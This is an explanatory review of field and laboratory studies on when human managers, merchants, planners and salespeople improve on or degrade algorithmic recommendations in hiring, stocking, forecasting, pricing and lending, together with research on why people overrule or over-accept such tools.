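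A manager might knowingly hire someone who will leave early but work fast, so output matters as well as tenure. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, which averaged 8.4 tasks. Neither estimate of the effect of exceptions on output is distinguishable from zero, so there is no good evidence that exceptions reduced it. But the comparison between managers rules out, with 95 percent confidence, an increase of more than about 0.08 tasks an hour. Managers who made more exceptions were therefore not giving up tenure for a gain in speed large enough to matter to the firm.

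### Doubts about the comparison

The study did not assign discretion at random, so differences in outcomes between managers who override often and those who rarely do may have other causes. One manager might keep getting weak applicants rated green and be right to pass them over. Hoffman and colleagues reply that the average manager hired from 18 pools, so bad luck should mostly even out. The problem would remain only if some managers repeatedly faced weaker greens than colleagues at the same location with similar-looking pools.

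They were also able to check, in part, how long passed-over applicants would have stayed, because some were hired at the same location in a later month. Greens hired this way stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but the difference is not statistically significant. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer and passed-over yellows about 12 percent longer, and both differences are statistically significant. Since a manager eventually chose these late hires, they may be better than the greens who were never hired. The evidence is therefore fairly good against hiring reds but weak against hiring yellows.

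A more serious gap is that the records show hires but not job offers. Suppose the manager with the small pool offers her two jobs to greens first, but two of the three turn her down. She hires the third green and a yellow. Her exception rate is 29 percent, although she followed the test exactly. If greens tend to refuse jobs at unpleasant workplaces, and workers there also quit sooner, workplaces with more exceptions will have shorter tenure even if the managers' judgement is excellent.

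Comparing managers within a location removes much of this problem. The result also held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only pools with at least as many greens as hires, which supplied 84 percent of the workers. However, the small pool would also be kept, since it has three greens for two jobs. Recruiters may also consider whether a candidate will refuse before they make an offer. Cowgill and Perkowski (2024), in *Delegation in Hiring*, describe how outside recruiters must satisfy an employer's preferences while anticipating which candidates will accept. A recruiter who skips a green because she expects a refusal is making an exception her firm might well approve of.

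Measuring quality by tenure favours the test, because its makers designed it largely to predict who would stay. Tenure is still a sensible measure for firms that lose half their workers within 99 days, but managers may have been pursuing other goals. Someone at the testing company told the economists that recruiters always have targets for filling jobs by a certain date and often, but not always, have targets for how long people stay. A manager who needs 20 people by the first of March may hire an applicant with a yellow score who can start at once. This counts as bias in the model, although the firm's own targets caused it.

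The result also depends somewhat on how exceptions are counted. Hoffman and colleagues tried three other measures. With full adjustments, exceptions were linked to shorter tenure on all three when the researchers compared managers, though one link was small and not statistically significant. When they compared locations, one measure showed a small, non-significant effect in the opposite direction. They call their findings robust, which is fair for the general pattern but less so for its exact size.

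Finally, the work was simple and solitary. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that a manager's private information may be more useful in complex jobs, and that managers who work alongside their hires have more chance to learn from their hiring mistakes.

### Later experiments

An experiment in hiring software engineers, a much more skilled job, came closer to taking the decision away from people. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a large company that had trained an algorithm on old résumés to predict who would get a job offer. The algorithm gave roughly 800 of about 40,000 applicants at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. Half of these 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the other half went to human screeners as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

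Candidates whom the algorithm picked but the screeners would have rejected were 14 percent more likely to pass the interview than candidates whom both would have chosen, and 18 percent more likely to accept an offer. Those who joined also wrote more code. The screeners also rated algorithm-approved candidates from 1 to 5. Their ratings somewhat predicted who would pass, but not once Cowgill took the algorithm's score into account. The draft is unfinished and omits some of its comparisons, so these results are less certain than a completed paper's would be.

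Cowgill's results support removing human override in one respect, because the screeners would have wrongly rejected many good people. But the screeners read the same résumés as the algorithm, so they had little information that it lacked, whereas the managers in the 15 firms could also draw on interviews. The algorithm could grant an interview but never deny one, so the experiment can't show what a company loses when nobody can override the software's rejections. People also still made the final hiring decisions.

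More recent experiments have mostly changed the information that recruiters get. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to interviews with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, fairly similar to those that Hoffman and colleagues studied. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports that AI interviews raised job offers by 12 percent, job starts by 18 percent and 30-day retention by 17 percent.

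Those percentages are for all applicants, including those who never got a job. Starts and retention rose by almost the same proportion, so the people who started were about as likely as before to stay 30 days. The gain came from hiring more people without a loss of quality, while recruiters kept full discretion.

*Better Together* (2025) gives an example of recruiters departing from an automated score for good reason. Some recruiters saw only a résumé and its score, while others also saw an AI-written report on a structured interview. The second group chose candidates with weaker résumé scores but stronger assessed skills. Hiring managers then interviewed the candidates without knowing which group had picked them. The second group's choices had an advantage, which grew when the researchers held the résumé fixed. Overriding one algorithm can evidently be sound when the decision rests on better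 information, even if that information comes from another algorithm.

Recruiters can also override too little. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI models that favoured some racial groups. Norton (2026) reports in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* that these people followed the biased recommendations up to about 90 percent of the time. Cowgill's screeners agreed with the algorithm on 60 percent of candidates when they judged independently, but on 85 percent when they knew its choice. If many recruiters defer this readily, a low override rate in hiring is not evidence that the software is right.

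### What follows for a ban

Every manager in the study by Hoffman and colleagues kept the power to overrule the test, so the study did not test a ban on overrides. People sometimes cite it as if it had. *Decision Traces* (2026), for instance, describes it as showing that removing managers' discretion improves the quality of hires. The average exception rate was 22 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, so a manager who made no exceptions would have been more than two standard deviations below the average. Few managers can have been close to zero, so an estimate for zero exceptions would be mostly extrapolation.

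In *The Hiring Revolution*, a later interview published by the economic consultancy Analysis Group, Hoffman also says that the pattern was not uniform across managers and does not mean that algorithms should replace human decisions entirely. The study recommends giving managers more feedback on their hires, tying their pay more closely to results, or limiting discretion for those who make the most exceptions. It also mentions later theoretical work in which a cap on exceptions can be the best policy.

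A ban on exceptions would also leave managers with much of their discretion. The average pool had 260 applicants, of whom about 125 were green, and managers hired about 49, so a manager who could hire only greens would still decide which 49 of the 125 to take. In the invented example, this rule would lower the average stay of hires from 151 days to 145 for the informed, unbiased manager and from 141 to 138 for the informed, biased manager, but raise it from 118 to 122 for the uninformed manager. Whether the firm gains therefore depends on how many of its managers are uninformed, which the study does not estimate. A ban on hiring reds while better-scoring applicants are available has stronger support, and some of the 15 firms already had policies against hiring people with low scores.

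Even that narrower ban would stop the firm from learning how reds perform. Managers had hired about 8 percent of reds, and without those hires Hoffman and colleagues could not have checked that reds left sooner. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) discusses a hypothetical employer who wants to reject applicants automatically with a model that predicts retention. Good forecasts for people the firm hired do not show that the model works for all applicants, and even an accurate model would not prove that automatic rejection improves recruitment. For example, an applicant may have an explanation for a career break that the model does not take into account. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, coded 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and found none that established that fully automated final decisions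 are safe.

Many employers also buy their software from the same few vendors, as the 15 firms did. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 percent for all ten, more than chance would produce. Such an applicant has ten chances that a manager will notice what the software missed if every employer allows overrides, but none if they all enforce its decisions. No single employer would see the pattern in its own records.

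## Evidence from stock, forecasts, prices and loans

A car-parts retailer ignored its merchants' overrides in randomly selected stores for a year, which came closer to removing the override than what the firms in the hiring study did. Most other studies of overrides, which cover demand forecasts, store orders and prices, did not include such an experiment.

### Removing car parts from the shelf

Car parts are hard to stock because there are many of them and each sells rarely. A car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), which describes the experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, parts retailers turn over their stock only about once a year. They also can't make customers wait for a part, because someone whose car won't run will buy it elsewhere.

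The retailer had a tool that used local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history to forecast demand for the part at each store. It flagged weak products for removal. The merchants, head-office buyers who choose what the stores carry, overrode more than half of these recommendations by keeping the parts on the shelf.

The retailer followed the tool in about 15 percent of the stores and the merchants in the rest. It chose the stores at random for each product, so the same store might drop a radiator on the tool's recommendation and keep a fuel pump on a merchant's. The researchers could then compare both decisions for the same product, even if merchants mostly overrode the tool on unusual products. Their main analysis covered 4,397 products that the tool had flagged in at least 30 stores. They measured profit as the margin on the parts sold minus the cost of holding the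 stock, which the company put at 25 percent of a product's cost.

The 5.77 percent loss over 12 months came from mature and declining products. Overrides raised profit by more than 23 percent on growth-stage products, which were new to the market.

Warranties explain much of this difference. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually has it repaired at a dealership, which gets parts straight from the manufacturer. An independent retailer sells few parts for these cars, so its tool has little sales history. But the merchants often talk to the manufacturers, who know how the parts are selling. Once a part has been on sale for years, the tool has sales records from many stores, and a merchant's contacts add little.

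The overall figure therefore depends on what a retailer sells. Suppose growth products would earn 10 percent of the flagged products' profit under the tool. If overrides raise profit by 23 percent on growth products but lower it by 5.77 percent overall, they must lower it by about 9 percent on the other flagged products. At those rates, a retailer would gain from overrides if growth products earned more than 28 percent of the flagged products' profit under the tool.

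The overall loss is also less certain than the difference between new and old products. The loss was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level in five of seven robustness checks, while the gain on growth products was significant at the 1 percent level in all seven. The experiment covered only one kind of override, so it can't show whether the merchants would have done better or worse than software at choosing new products to add.

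Choi, Forker and colleagues studied individual overrides at a car-parts retailer, where a handful of managers can change a predictive model's advice on which parts each store should stock (*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, FM magazine). In the product category studied, managers overrode about 48 percent of the recommendations. In 38 percent of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, so only about one override in five was right. In another 10 percent of decisions, they accepted a recommendation they could have improved.

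The overrides may not have lost money, even though only one in five succeeded. By the break-even formula, they would pay if an uncorrected error cost more than 3.8 times as much as a wrongful override. In the supermarket data, a lost sale cost 4.14 times as much as a surplus unit. If that ratio held for car parts, overrides that added stock, which made up 93 percent of overrides at company-owned stores, could roughly break even.

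At independently owned stores, 37 percent of overrides reduced stock, compared with 7 percent at company stores. Managers said the independent owners worried more about cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. Managers who gave in to these owners often left out parts that would probably have sold.

Managers' judgement was more valuable for new parts and for parts with volatile demand, but they overrode only slightly more often in those cases. The odds of an override were 10 percent higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which is the difference between override rates of about 50 percent and 48 percent. The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not assign overrides at random. When a store didn't stock a part, they had to estimate whether it would have sold.

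### Adjusting demand forecasts

Forecasts are easier to judge than stocking decisions, because sales show how far off both the software and the person were. If the software predicts sales of 600 units, a planner raises the forecast to 650 and customers buy 580, the software is off by 20 and the planner by 70. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) assessed more than 60,000 forecasts this way at four companies based in Britain. The companies were a drug manufacturer, a food manufacturer, a manufacturer of household cleaning products and a national retailer.

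The software was simple by today's standards. It mostly used exponential smoothing, which forecasts sales from an average of past sales that gives recent ones the most weight. It did not account for upcoming promotions or price changes, so planners had good reason to intervene before them.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that planners changed 92 percent of the forecasts at the food company, 63 percent at the pharmaceutical company and 61 percent at the maker of cleaning products. At the retailer they changed 14 percent in one product group and 8 percent in another. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) suggests that the retailer's planners lacked the time to change more, since four of them had to produce over 26,000 forecasts a week. The pharmaceutical company held 17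 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

It mattered a great deal whether planners raised or lowered a forecast. The table shows the error in the manufacturers' forecasts, as a percentage of actual sales, before and after planners changed them.

| Direction of change | Forecasts | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
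| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

Downward changes reduced both the median and the mean error. Upward changes slightly reduced the median error, but a few very bad ones pushed up the mean. Together, the changes reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor upward changes to planners and their sales colleagues being too optimistic about promotions and price cuts.

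Large changes were more reliable than small ones. When planners made a larger-than-median increase, sales exceeded the software's forecast 74 percent of the time. For smaller increases the figure was only 55 percent, little better than chance. Planners were right about the direction of 79 percent of large reductions and 63 percent of small ones. Fildes and Goodwin think that planners make a large change only when they have solid information, because their superiors will notice if it goes wrong. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes just to show that they were doing their job.

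The 2006 study tested a rule that blocks small changes, along with other rules, on later data that the researchers had set aside. The table gives the mean error for the manufacturers under each rule.

| Forecast used | Where planners went up | Where planners went down |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's forecast | 42.5% | 29.8% |
| Software's forecast | 32.3% | 52.6% |
| Software's forecast plus half the planner's change | 38.1% | 49.3% |
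| Planner's forecast, with the smaller half of changes cancelled | 45.1% | 36.0% |

Blocking the smaller half of the changes made both groups of forecasts worse. Many of the small reductions should have been larger, so cancelling them lost some accuracy. Cancelling every increase would have reduced the mean error on those products by about ten points, but halving the increases would have given a lower median error than cancelling them. The best rule therefore depends partly on how much a company minds a few very large errors.

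Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if planners could only have reduced forecasts, their changes would have improved the mean error by more than 20 points. That matches the average gain on the reductions alone. Spread over all 7,405 forecasts the planners changed, the gain would have been about nine points, still much better than 3.6. But Fildes and Goodwin don't think most companies could realistically ban increases, because the software can't predict the effect of a promotion.

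One weakness of the study is that the software was often poor. At the retailer, its forecasts were less accurate on average than assuming that sales would equal those of the week before. Planners who improved on these forecasts might not improve on those of a well-tuned system. Another weakness is that a planner who lowered a forecast could cause a shortage, which would reduce sales and make the lower forecast look more accurate than it was.

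Third, Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer's planners were often trying to estimate how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than forecast demand itself. Their increases roughly doubled the mean forecast error, from 32 to 65 percent, and 83 percent of those increases were too large or in the wrong direction. If average demand is 500 units, 550 may be a bad forecast but a sensible amount to stock. However, the planners had never worked out how much extra stock was worth paying for.

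*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) found the same pattern in about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and increases were again more likely to do harm. Large reductions did best. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. A statistical correction for planners' usual biases made the adjusted forecasts more accurate.

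### From accuracy to profit

A more accurate forecast does not always increase profit, because an error of ten units costs far more on a part that earns much of the company's profit than on a cheap part that hardly sells. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, measured both accuracy and profit in a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts stores. An algorithm used demand forecasts to manage the stock of 17,476 products. For some products it used its own forecasts, and for others merchants could change the forecasts first.

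Kesavan and colleagues found that profit was 4.92 percent higher with the merchants' changes than under full automation, the opposite of Kesavan and Kushwaha's earlier result. The tenth of products that had earned the most profit the year before accounted for about two-thirds of the net gain, and the top fifth accounted for 97 percent. Overrides reduced profit in the second, third and fourth tenths from the bottom, although the loss in the second was only weakly significant. If merchants had changed forecasts only in the top three tenths, the total gain would have been about 7 percent larger.

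Merchants did not concentrate their overrides on the products where overrides helped. Among established products, they changed the forecasts for 82 percent of high-margin products and 79 percent of low-margin ones. Growth products again benefited most, but there were only 521 of them.

The researchers also worked out when a person's changes make forecasts more accurate. Let ε be the software's error and η the change that the merchant makes. The variance of the error after the change is

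var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The term var(η) is always positive, so every set of changes adds some noise. The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Their changes reduce the variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). So merchants with private information can still make forecasts worse if they also react to too many other things.

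In this experiment, the merchants' changes added a variance of about 2,361, and the covariance was about −2,065. The net effect was 2,361 − 2 × 2,065, or roughly −1,768, so the changes removed more noise than they added. The average change was only 0.32 units, so the improvement came from telling products apart rather than correcting software that was always a little too high or too low.

Overrides added more profit on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, but they did not measurably improve forecast accuracy for either group. A study of forecast accuracy, like that of the four British companies, could have missed this benefit.

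The two spare-parts experiments gave opposite overall results, and several differences could explain why. In the first, a merchant's veto replaced the tool's decision, while in the second the algorithm made the decision using information from merchants. After the first experiment, George Mason University suggested a similar division of labour, in which buyers would choose the products and the algorithm would allocate them to stores. The first experiment also covered only products that the tool had judged weak, so it may have left out many of the profitable products on which merchants later proved most useful.

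The second experiment involved only 24 merchants, so a few very good ones could have produced much of the gain. The products that merchants could adjust also had slightly higher markups to begin with, though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

### Ordering for the store

Employees may also change an order for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Van Donselaar and colleagues analysed orders, deliveries and sales for 19,417 combinations of product and store at five supermarkets. Managers regularly moved orders that the system had proposed for peak days to earlier, quieter days.

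The system ignored the work of handling the goods. For example, it might propose a large delivery for Saturday, when the store is full of customers. A manager who moves the delivery to Thursday pays to hold the stock for two more days, but her staff can unpack it when they have time. Her change is a mistake if you count only the cost of stock. The pattern of changes suggested that managers were improving on the system by allowing for handling costs and for the extra sales from fuller shelves. For instance, the size of a case relative to a product's average sales helped predict their changes.

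The researchers then used the managers' behaviour to write a rule that modified the system's proposals automatically. The rule did better than the managers because it spread the work more evenly while keeping a similar average level of stock. This is evidence that a company can learn from overrides what its system has left out. Once the company knows, it can often add the missing factor to the software, and a manager no longer needs to correct every order.

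This study was not an experiment, and it inferred the managers' reasons from patterns in their orders. It compared workload and stock but not profit. Its results may not apply to stores where unpacking is a smaller part of the cost.

A field experiment on automatic ordering gives a less favourable picture of store managers. According to *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, they delayed orders that the system recommended and placed orders when it recommended none. When they did follow a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity.

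Managers overrode the system most when its recommendations were most precise, and followed it more when its recommendations were poor. The researchers call this a compliance trap. For example, if a product sells about ten packs every day, the software will nearly always be right and managers have little to add, yet this is where they override it. They accept its advice on a product whose sales vary between two and 40 packs a day, where their judgement could be useful. The researchers interpret this as managers trusting themselves with easy decisions and turning to the system for hard ones.

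At Choi and colleagues' retailer, managers intervened slightly more when demand was volatile. The difference may be due to who was deciding. A head-office manager responsible for one category of parts probably has more time and better sources of information about a difficult product than someone who runs a whole store.

### Car loans

A salesperson who sets a price can learn things from the customer that headquarters doesn't know. Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, studied a company that made car loans through dealers. Headquarters set a list price, in effect an interest rate, for each type of loan, and local salespeople could change it for individual customers.

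The hard part was estimating what customers would have done at the list price. Suppose two borrowers have the same credit record. The salesperson senses that one has no other offer and offers that borrower 7 percent, but offers 5 percent to the other, who is shopping around. If both accept, someone who saw only the rates and the outcomes might conclude that borrowers don't care about the rate.

The researchers used a control function to deal with this. They first predicted each price from recorded facts, then used the unexplained part of the price as a clue to what the salesperson knew about the customer. Including that clue in a model of demand helps to separate the effect of the price from that of the customer's eagerness. They could then estimate how many borrowers would have accepted the list price and how much profit the lender would have made.

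They estimated that the salespeople's changes raised profit by about 11 percent, but that a central system that optimised prices with data could have earned up to 20 percent more than the company actually did. If the list prices would have earned 100, the salespeople's prices earned about 111 and the central system could have earned up to about 133.

The salespeople did well partly because the list prices were crude, and local discretion made up for some of the missing detail. According to Columbia Business School's *Dealing in Data* (2014), the simulated system used the same information that headquarters had used for its list prices, but set a separate price for each market. The study therefore supports keeping discretion at a company with a basic price list, but much less so at one with good pricing software.

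*Setting prices centrally with optimization yields higher profits than local pricing*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, describes the best arrangement as a hybrid that limits salespeople's discretion but still uses what they know about individual deals. The evidence therefore does not show that a company should remove all discretion.

The 20 percent comes from a simulation, and no borrower saw the optimised prices. Columbia's summary of an earlier version put the possible gain at 27 percent, which suggests the figure is sensitive to how the researchers model demand. Phillips also worked for Nomis Solutions, a company that sells pricing software to lenders. The study measured only the lender's profit, which can rise at the borrower's expense, for example when a salesperson charges more to a borrower who seems to have no alternative.

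Phillips and his co-authors studied loan prices, but lenders also decide how much credit to give. In a field experiment, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) reportedly found that lenders did better when they could adjust an AI-based credit model than when they had to rely on it alone.

### Pricing metal

In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer asked whether software could replace salespeople at an American company that supplies aluminium and steel to local industry. The company sells thousands of products, cuts them to order and lets its salespeople price each quote.

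For each salesperson, the researchers built a model that imitated her past pricing, using facts such as metal cost, order size and the client. The model did not use data on whether clients had accepted her prices, so it learned her habits, including her mistakes. It also had less information than she did, since she might hear on the phone that an order was urgent and realise that the client would pay more.

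Such a model can still beat the person it copies, because it is consistent. A salesperson may quote different prices for identical orders because she lost a sale that morning or was impressed by something a client said. The model gives both orders the price she would normally charge. Consistency helps if her usual judgement is good and most of her departures from it are noise.

The researchers wanted the model to set prices by default, with salespeople stepping in for unusual orders. The company considered the stakes too high, so the researchers could only show the model's prices as recommendations. Over eight business days, they randomly divided more than 2,000 quotes into two groups. Each salesperson saw her own model's price only for quotes in the first group, and could then keep her price or change it. Profit per product line was $10.95, or 11 percent, higher in the first group than in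 the second.

The salespeople always set the final price, so the researchers had to simulate full automation. They estimated that using the model's price for every quote would have earned 4.9 percent more than the salespeople's prices. The best policy in the simulation was a hybrid that sent each quote to the model or the salesperson, depending on which was predicted to earn more. It raised profit by 7.8 percent over the salespeople's prices. The quotes it left to salespeople tended to be more complex, with more items or special processing.

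In the hybrid, software also decided when a person should take over. A salesperson could not choose to change the price of a routine order, but she had full control of complex ones. This removes the override where her changes are mostly noise. But an order's urgency, like the broken leg, may not show up in the company's records.

The 11 percent from advice and the 4.9 percent from automation don't show that advice is better, because the first was measured and the second relies on a model of how clients respond to prices. The experiment also lasted only eight days, a short time in a business with long-standing clients. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a field experiment at a pharmacy chain where managers began to use their new pricing powers only after two months. The same salespeople also handled both groups of quotes, so some of the benefit may have spread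 to the quotes made without advice.

### Where overrides helped and where they hurt

The results in the table have different baselines, so the percentages can't be ranked. For example, Phillips and colleagues measured salespeople against a list price, while both spare-parts experiments measured merchants against a forecasting system.

| Study | Algorithm and design | Overall result | Overrides did better with | Overrides did worse with |
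|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Forecasting tool that flagged parts for removal; stores randomised within each product | Overrides cut profit by 5.77% | Growth-stage products | Mature and declining products |
| Choi and colleagues | Predictive model for stocking parts; decisions assessed afterwards | About one override in five was right | New parts and volatile demand | Pressure from independent store owners |
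| Fildes and colleagues (2009) | Simple statistical forecasts; errors compared before and after changes | Accuracy improved at three of four companies | Large changes and reductions | Small changes and increases |
| Kesavan and colleagues | Stock algorithm fed by demand forecasts; field experiment across products | Overrides raised profit by 4.92% | High-margin and growth products | Some low-margin products |
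| Van Donselaar and colleagues | Automated order proposals; analysis of orders and sales | Managers improved on the system, and a rule learned from them did better still | Handling work and shelf availability, which the system ignored | Spreading the workload, compared with the learned rule |
| *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* | Automated order recommendations; field experiment | Managers departed most from the best recommendations | Demand that was hard to forecast | Stable demand |
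| Phillips and colleagues | List prices for car loans and simulated central optimisation; statistical model of demand | Discretion raised profit by about 11%; optimisation could have added up to 20% | Crude list prices | Optimised central prices |
| Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer | Models of each salesperson's pricing; randomised advice, then simulated automation | Advice raised profit by 11%; simulated full automation beat salespeople by 4.9% | Complex or unusual quotes | Routine quotes |

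## Why people overrule good recommendations and accept bad ones

In the field studies, employees often overrode the software where they had little to add. Some store managers changed its most precise recommendations, and car-parts merchants changed forecasts for low-margin products almost as often as for high-margin ones. If a company can address the causes of mistaken overrides like these, it may be able to reduce them without removing employees' power to override.

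### Losing trust after an error

People tend to lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory read business-school students' application files and predicted how each student had ranked among their classmates, on a scale of 0 to 100. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Three groups began with 15 practice cases. After each case, one group learned how close the model had come, another learned how close they had come themselves, and the third learned both. A fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for ten more cases.

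People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even though its average error was 22 points and theirs was 27. They rated their confidence in the model at about 2.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.1 among those who hadn't seen its results. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Seeing the model's results also made people less likely to choose it when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so pride in their own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

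An employee who works with a system every day is bound to see it fail. If she handles 200 orders a week and the system gets 95 percent of them right, she will see about ten mistakes. She rarely finds out how many she would have made herself. Even knowing that might not help much, because study participants who saw both their own record and the model's, and usually saw that the model did better, were among the least likely to choose it.

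The experiments tested how seeing an algorithm err affects people's willingness to use it, not whether people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm Appreciation* that others have cited the experiments as if they measured how often people use algorithms. Participants in the experiments also made one choice for all ten cases, whereas an employee with discretion can accept most recommendations and change a few.

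### Incentives

An employee may also override a recommendation because doing so serves her own goals better than it serves the company's. For example, some Amazon managers wanted spare workers for their own area. Similarly, the bias term in the hiring model by Hoffman and colleagues covers recruiters who hire to meet a deadline. A company can address this by changing what it rewards.

Even when everyone wants accuracy, how a company measures it can affect whether people use a model. In another of their 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues paid 206 people under three rules. Some earned a dollar for each prediction within five points of the truth, others earned a dollar for each within 20 points, and the rest received a bonus based on their average error. People with the 20-point target chose the model less often than people paid by average error. They also chose it less often than people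 with the five-point target, though that difference was just short of statistical significance.

The lenient target made participants more confident in their own predictions, presumably because the task seemed easier. Using the model would still have earned them more on average. A supermarket that pays staff a bonus for keeping waste below a generous limit might likewise make them more confident in their own judgment.

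### Old habits at Zara

People do not always follow good advice, even when they would earn more by doing so. At the fashion retailer Zara, managers who set clearance prices earned more when revenue was higher, and the pricing software was designed to maximise that revenue. In a 2008 pilot, the software increased clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. When Zara began a wider rollout in 2010, it therefore expected managers to follow the software's recommendations willingly.

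Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found in *Believing in Analytics* that managers often overrode the prices that software recommended for Zara stores. In the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted 61 percent of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46 percent where franchises ran them. When they overrode the software, they usually set a lower price. The median recommendation was to leave a price unchanged that week, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20 percent.

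Managers were still following the rule they had used before the software arrived, which was to cut the price of a group of products if, at the current rate of sale, the stock would outlast the clearance period. They had also merged price groups to have fewer prices to set.

A store can earn more by leaving some stock unsold. Suppose it has 100 shirts left. At €15 it would sell 70 and take in €1,050, and at €10 it would sell all 100 and take in €1,000. The higher price is better if disposing of the 30 unsold shirts costs nothing, but a manager will notice those shirts on the rail more easily than the €50 she would lose by cutting the price to sell them.

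The pattern of overrides fits this explanation. The chance of an override rose by about one percentage point for each additional week the stock would last, and the overrides also became larger. Each additional price group raised the chance by 2.6 points where Zara owned the stores but lowered it by 1.5 points in franchise countries. The decrease suggests some managers there left the more complicated problems to the software, though the evidence for this is weaker.

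Status quo bias is a preference for the existing way of doing things. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not observe what the rejected prices would have earned, so their view that the overrides were mostly mistakes rests largely on the 2008 pilot. A manager who cut prices before a heatwave, for example, may have been right.

### Expensive drugs

*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain where managers' attention also seems to have influenced prices. When the chain let store managers set prices, they tended to raise those of expensive drugs, and the chain lost sales and revenue. The effect was strongest among less experienced managers and in stores with little competition.

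The researchers then asked people in a laboratory to set prices. They also tended to set prices too high, and they overpriced by more when they had to click to see how demand depended on price than when the screen showed it directly. When they could choose from a list of products, they concentrated on the expensive ones. Adding 5 percent to the price of an €80 drug brings in €4 more per pack, compared with 20 cents for a €4 drug, so raising the expensive drug's price looks more profitable if you forget that some customers will stop buying it.

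However, profit can rise even when revenue falls. Suppose a drug costs the chain €60 and sells 100 packs at €80. If a manager raises the price to €88 and sales drop to 80 packs, revenue falls from €8,000 to €7,040 but profit rises from €2,000 to €2,240. The lost revenue is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than it appears, particularly in stores whose customers have few alternatives.

### Missing the worst errors

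People can also accept too many recommendations. Prison authorities in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to predict which inmates will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, users agree with the tool 96.8 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the inmates it predicts will reoffend actually do. Reoffending is hard to predict, so some false alarms may be unavoidable, but agreement this high suggests users rarely question the tool.

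Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that people who often overrode recommendations still missed the worst mistakes. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how 20 American school pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person, which the researchers had selected to be almost identical. One group had to accept the recommendations, while the other could change them freely.

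Participants who could change the recommendations did so 63 percent of the time, and their predictions were slightly worse as a result. Their predictions were off by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who had to accept the recommendations. They changed 60 percent of the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 points, and 64 percent of the others. Their changes to the least accurate recommendations were also smaller, averaging 9.6 points compared with 11.3 for the others.

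The same people can override too often and still miss many of the worst recommendations. At these rates, out of 1,000 recommendations, they would change 480 of the 750 better ones and leave 100 of the 250 worst unchanged. If a company persuaded them to make half as many changes but they chose them no more carefully, they would change only 240 of the better recommendations but leave 175 of the worst unchanged. If it encouraged them to step in more often, they would leave fewer of the worst unchanged but change more of the better ones. To reduce both kinds of mistake, they would have to get better at choosing which recommendations to change.

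People choose badly which recommendations to override when they react to something other than the size of the error. A Zara manager reacts to visible stock, and an employee who remembers last week's mistake may reject a sound order today. A serious error can also look ordinary. A proposal to order twelve packs looks the same whether the stock count is right or wrong.

Prejudice can prompt overrides too. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite Albright's study of a Kentucky bail reform that set a default decision based on risk scores. Judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

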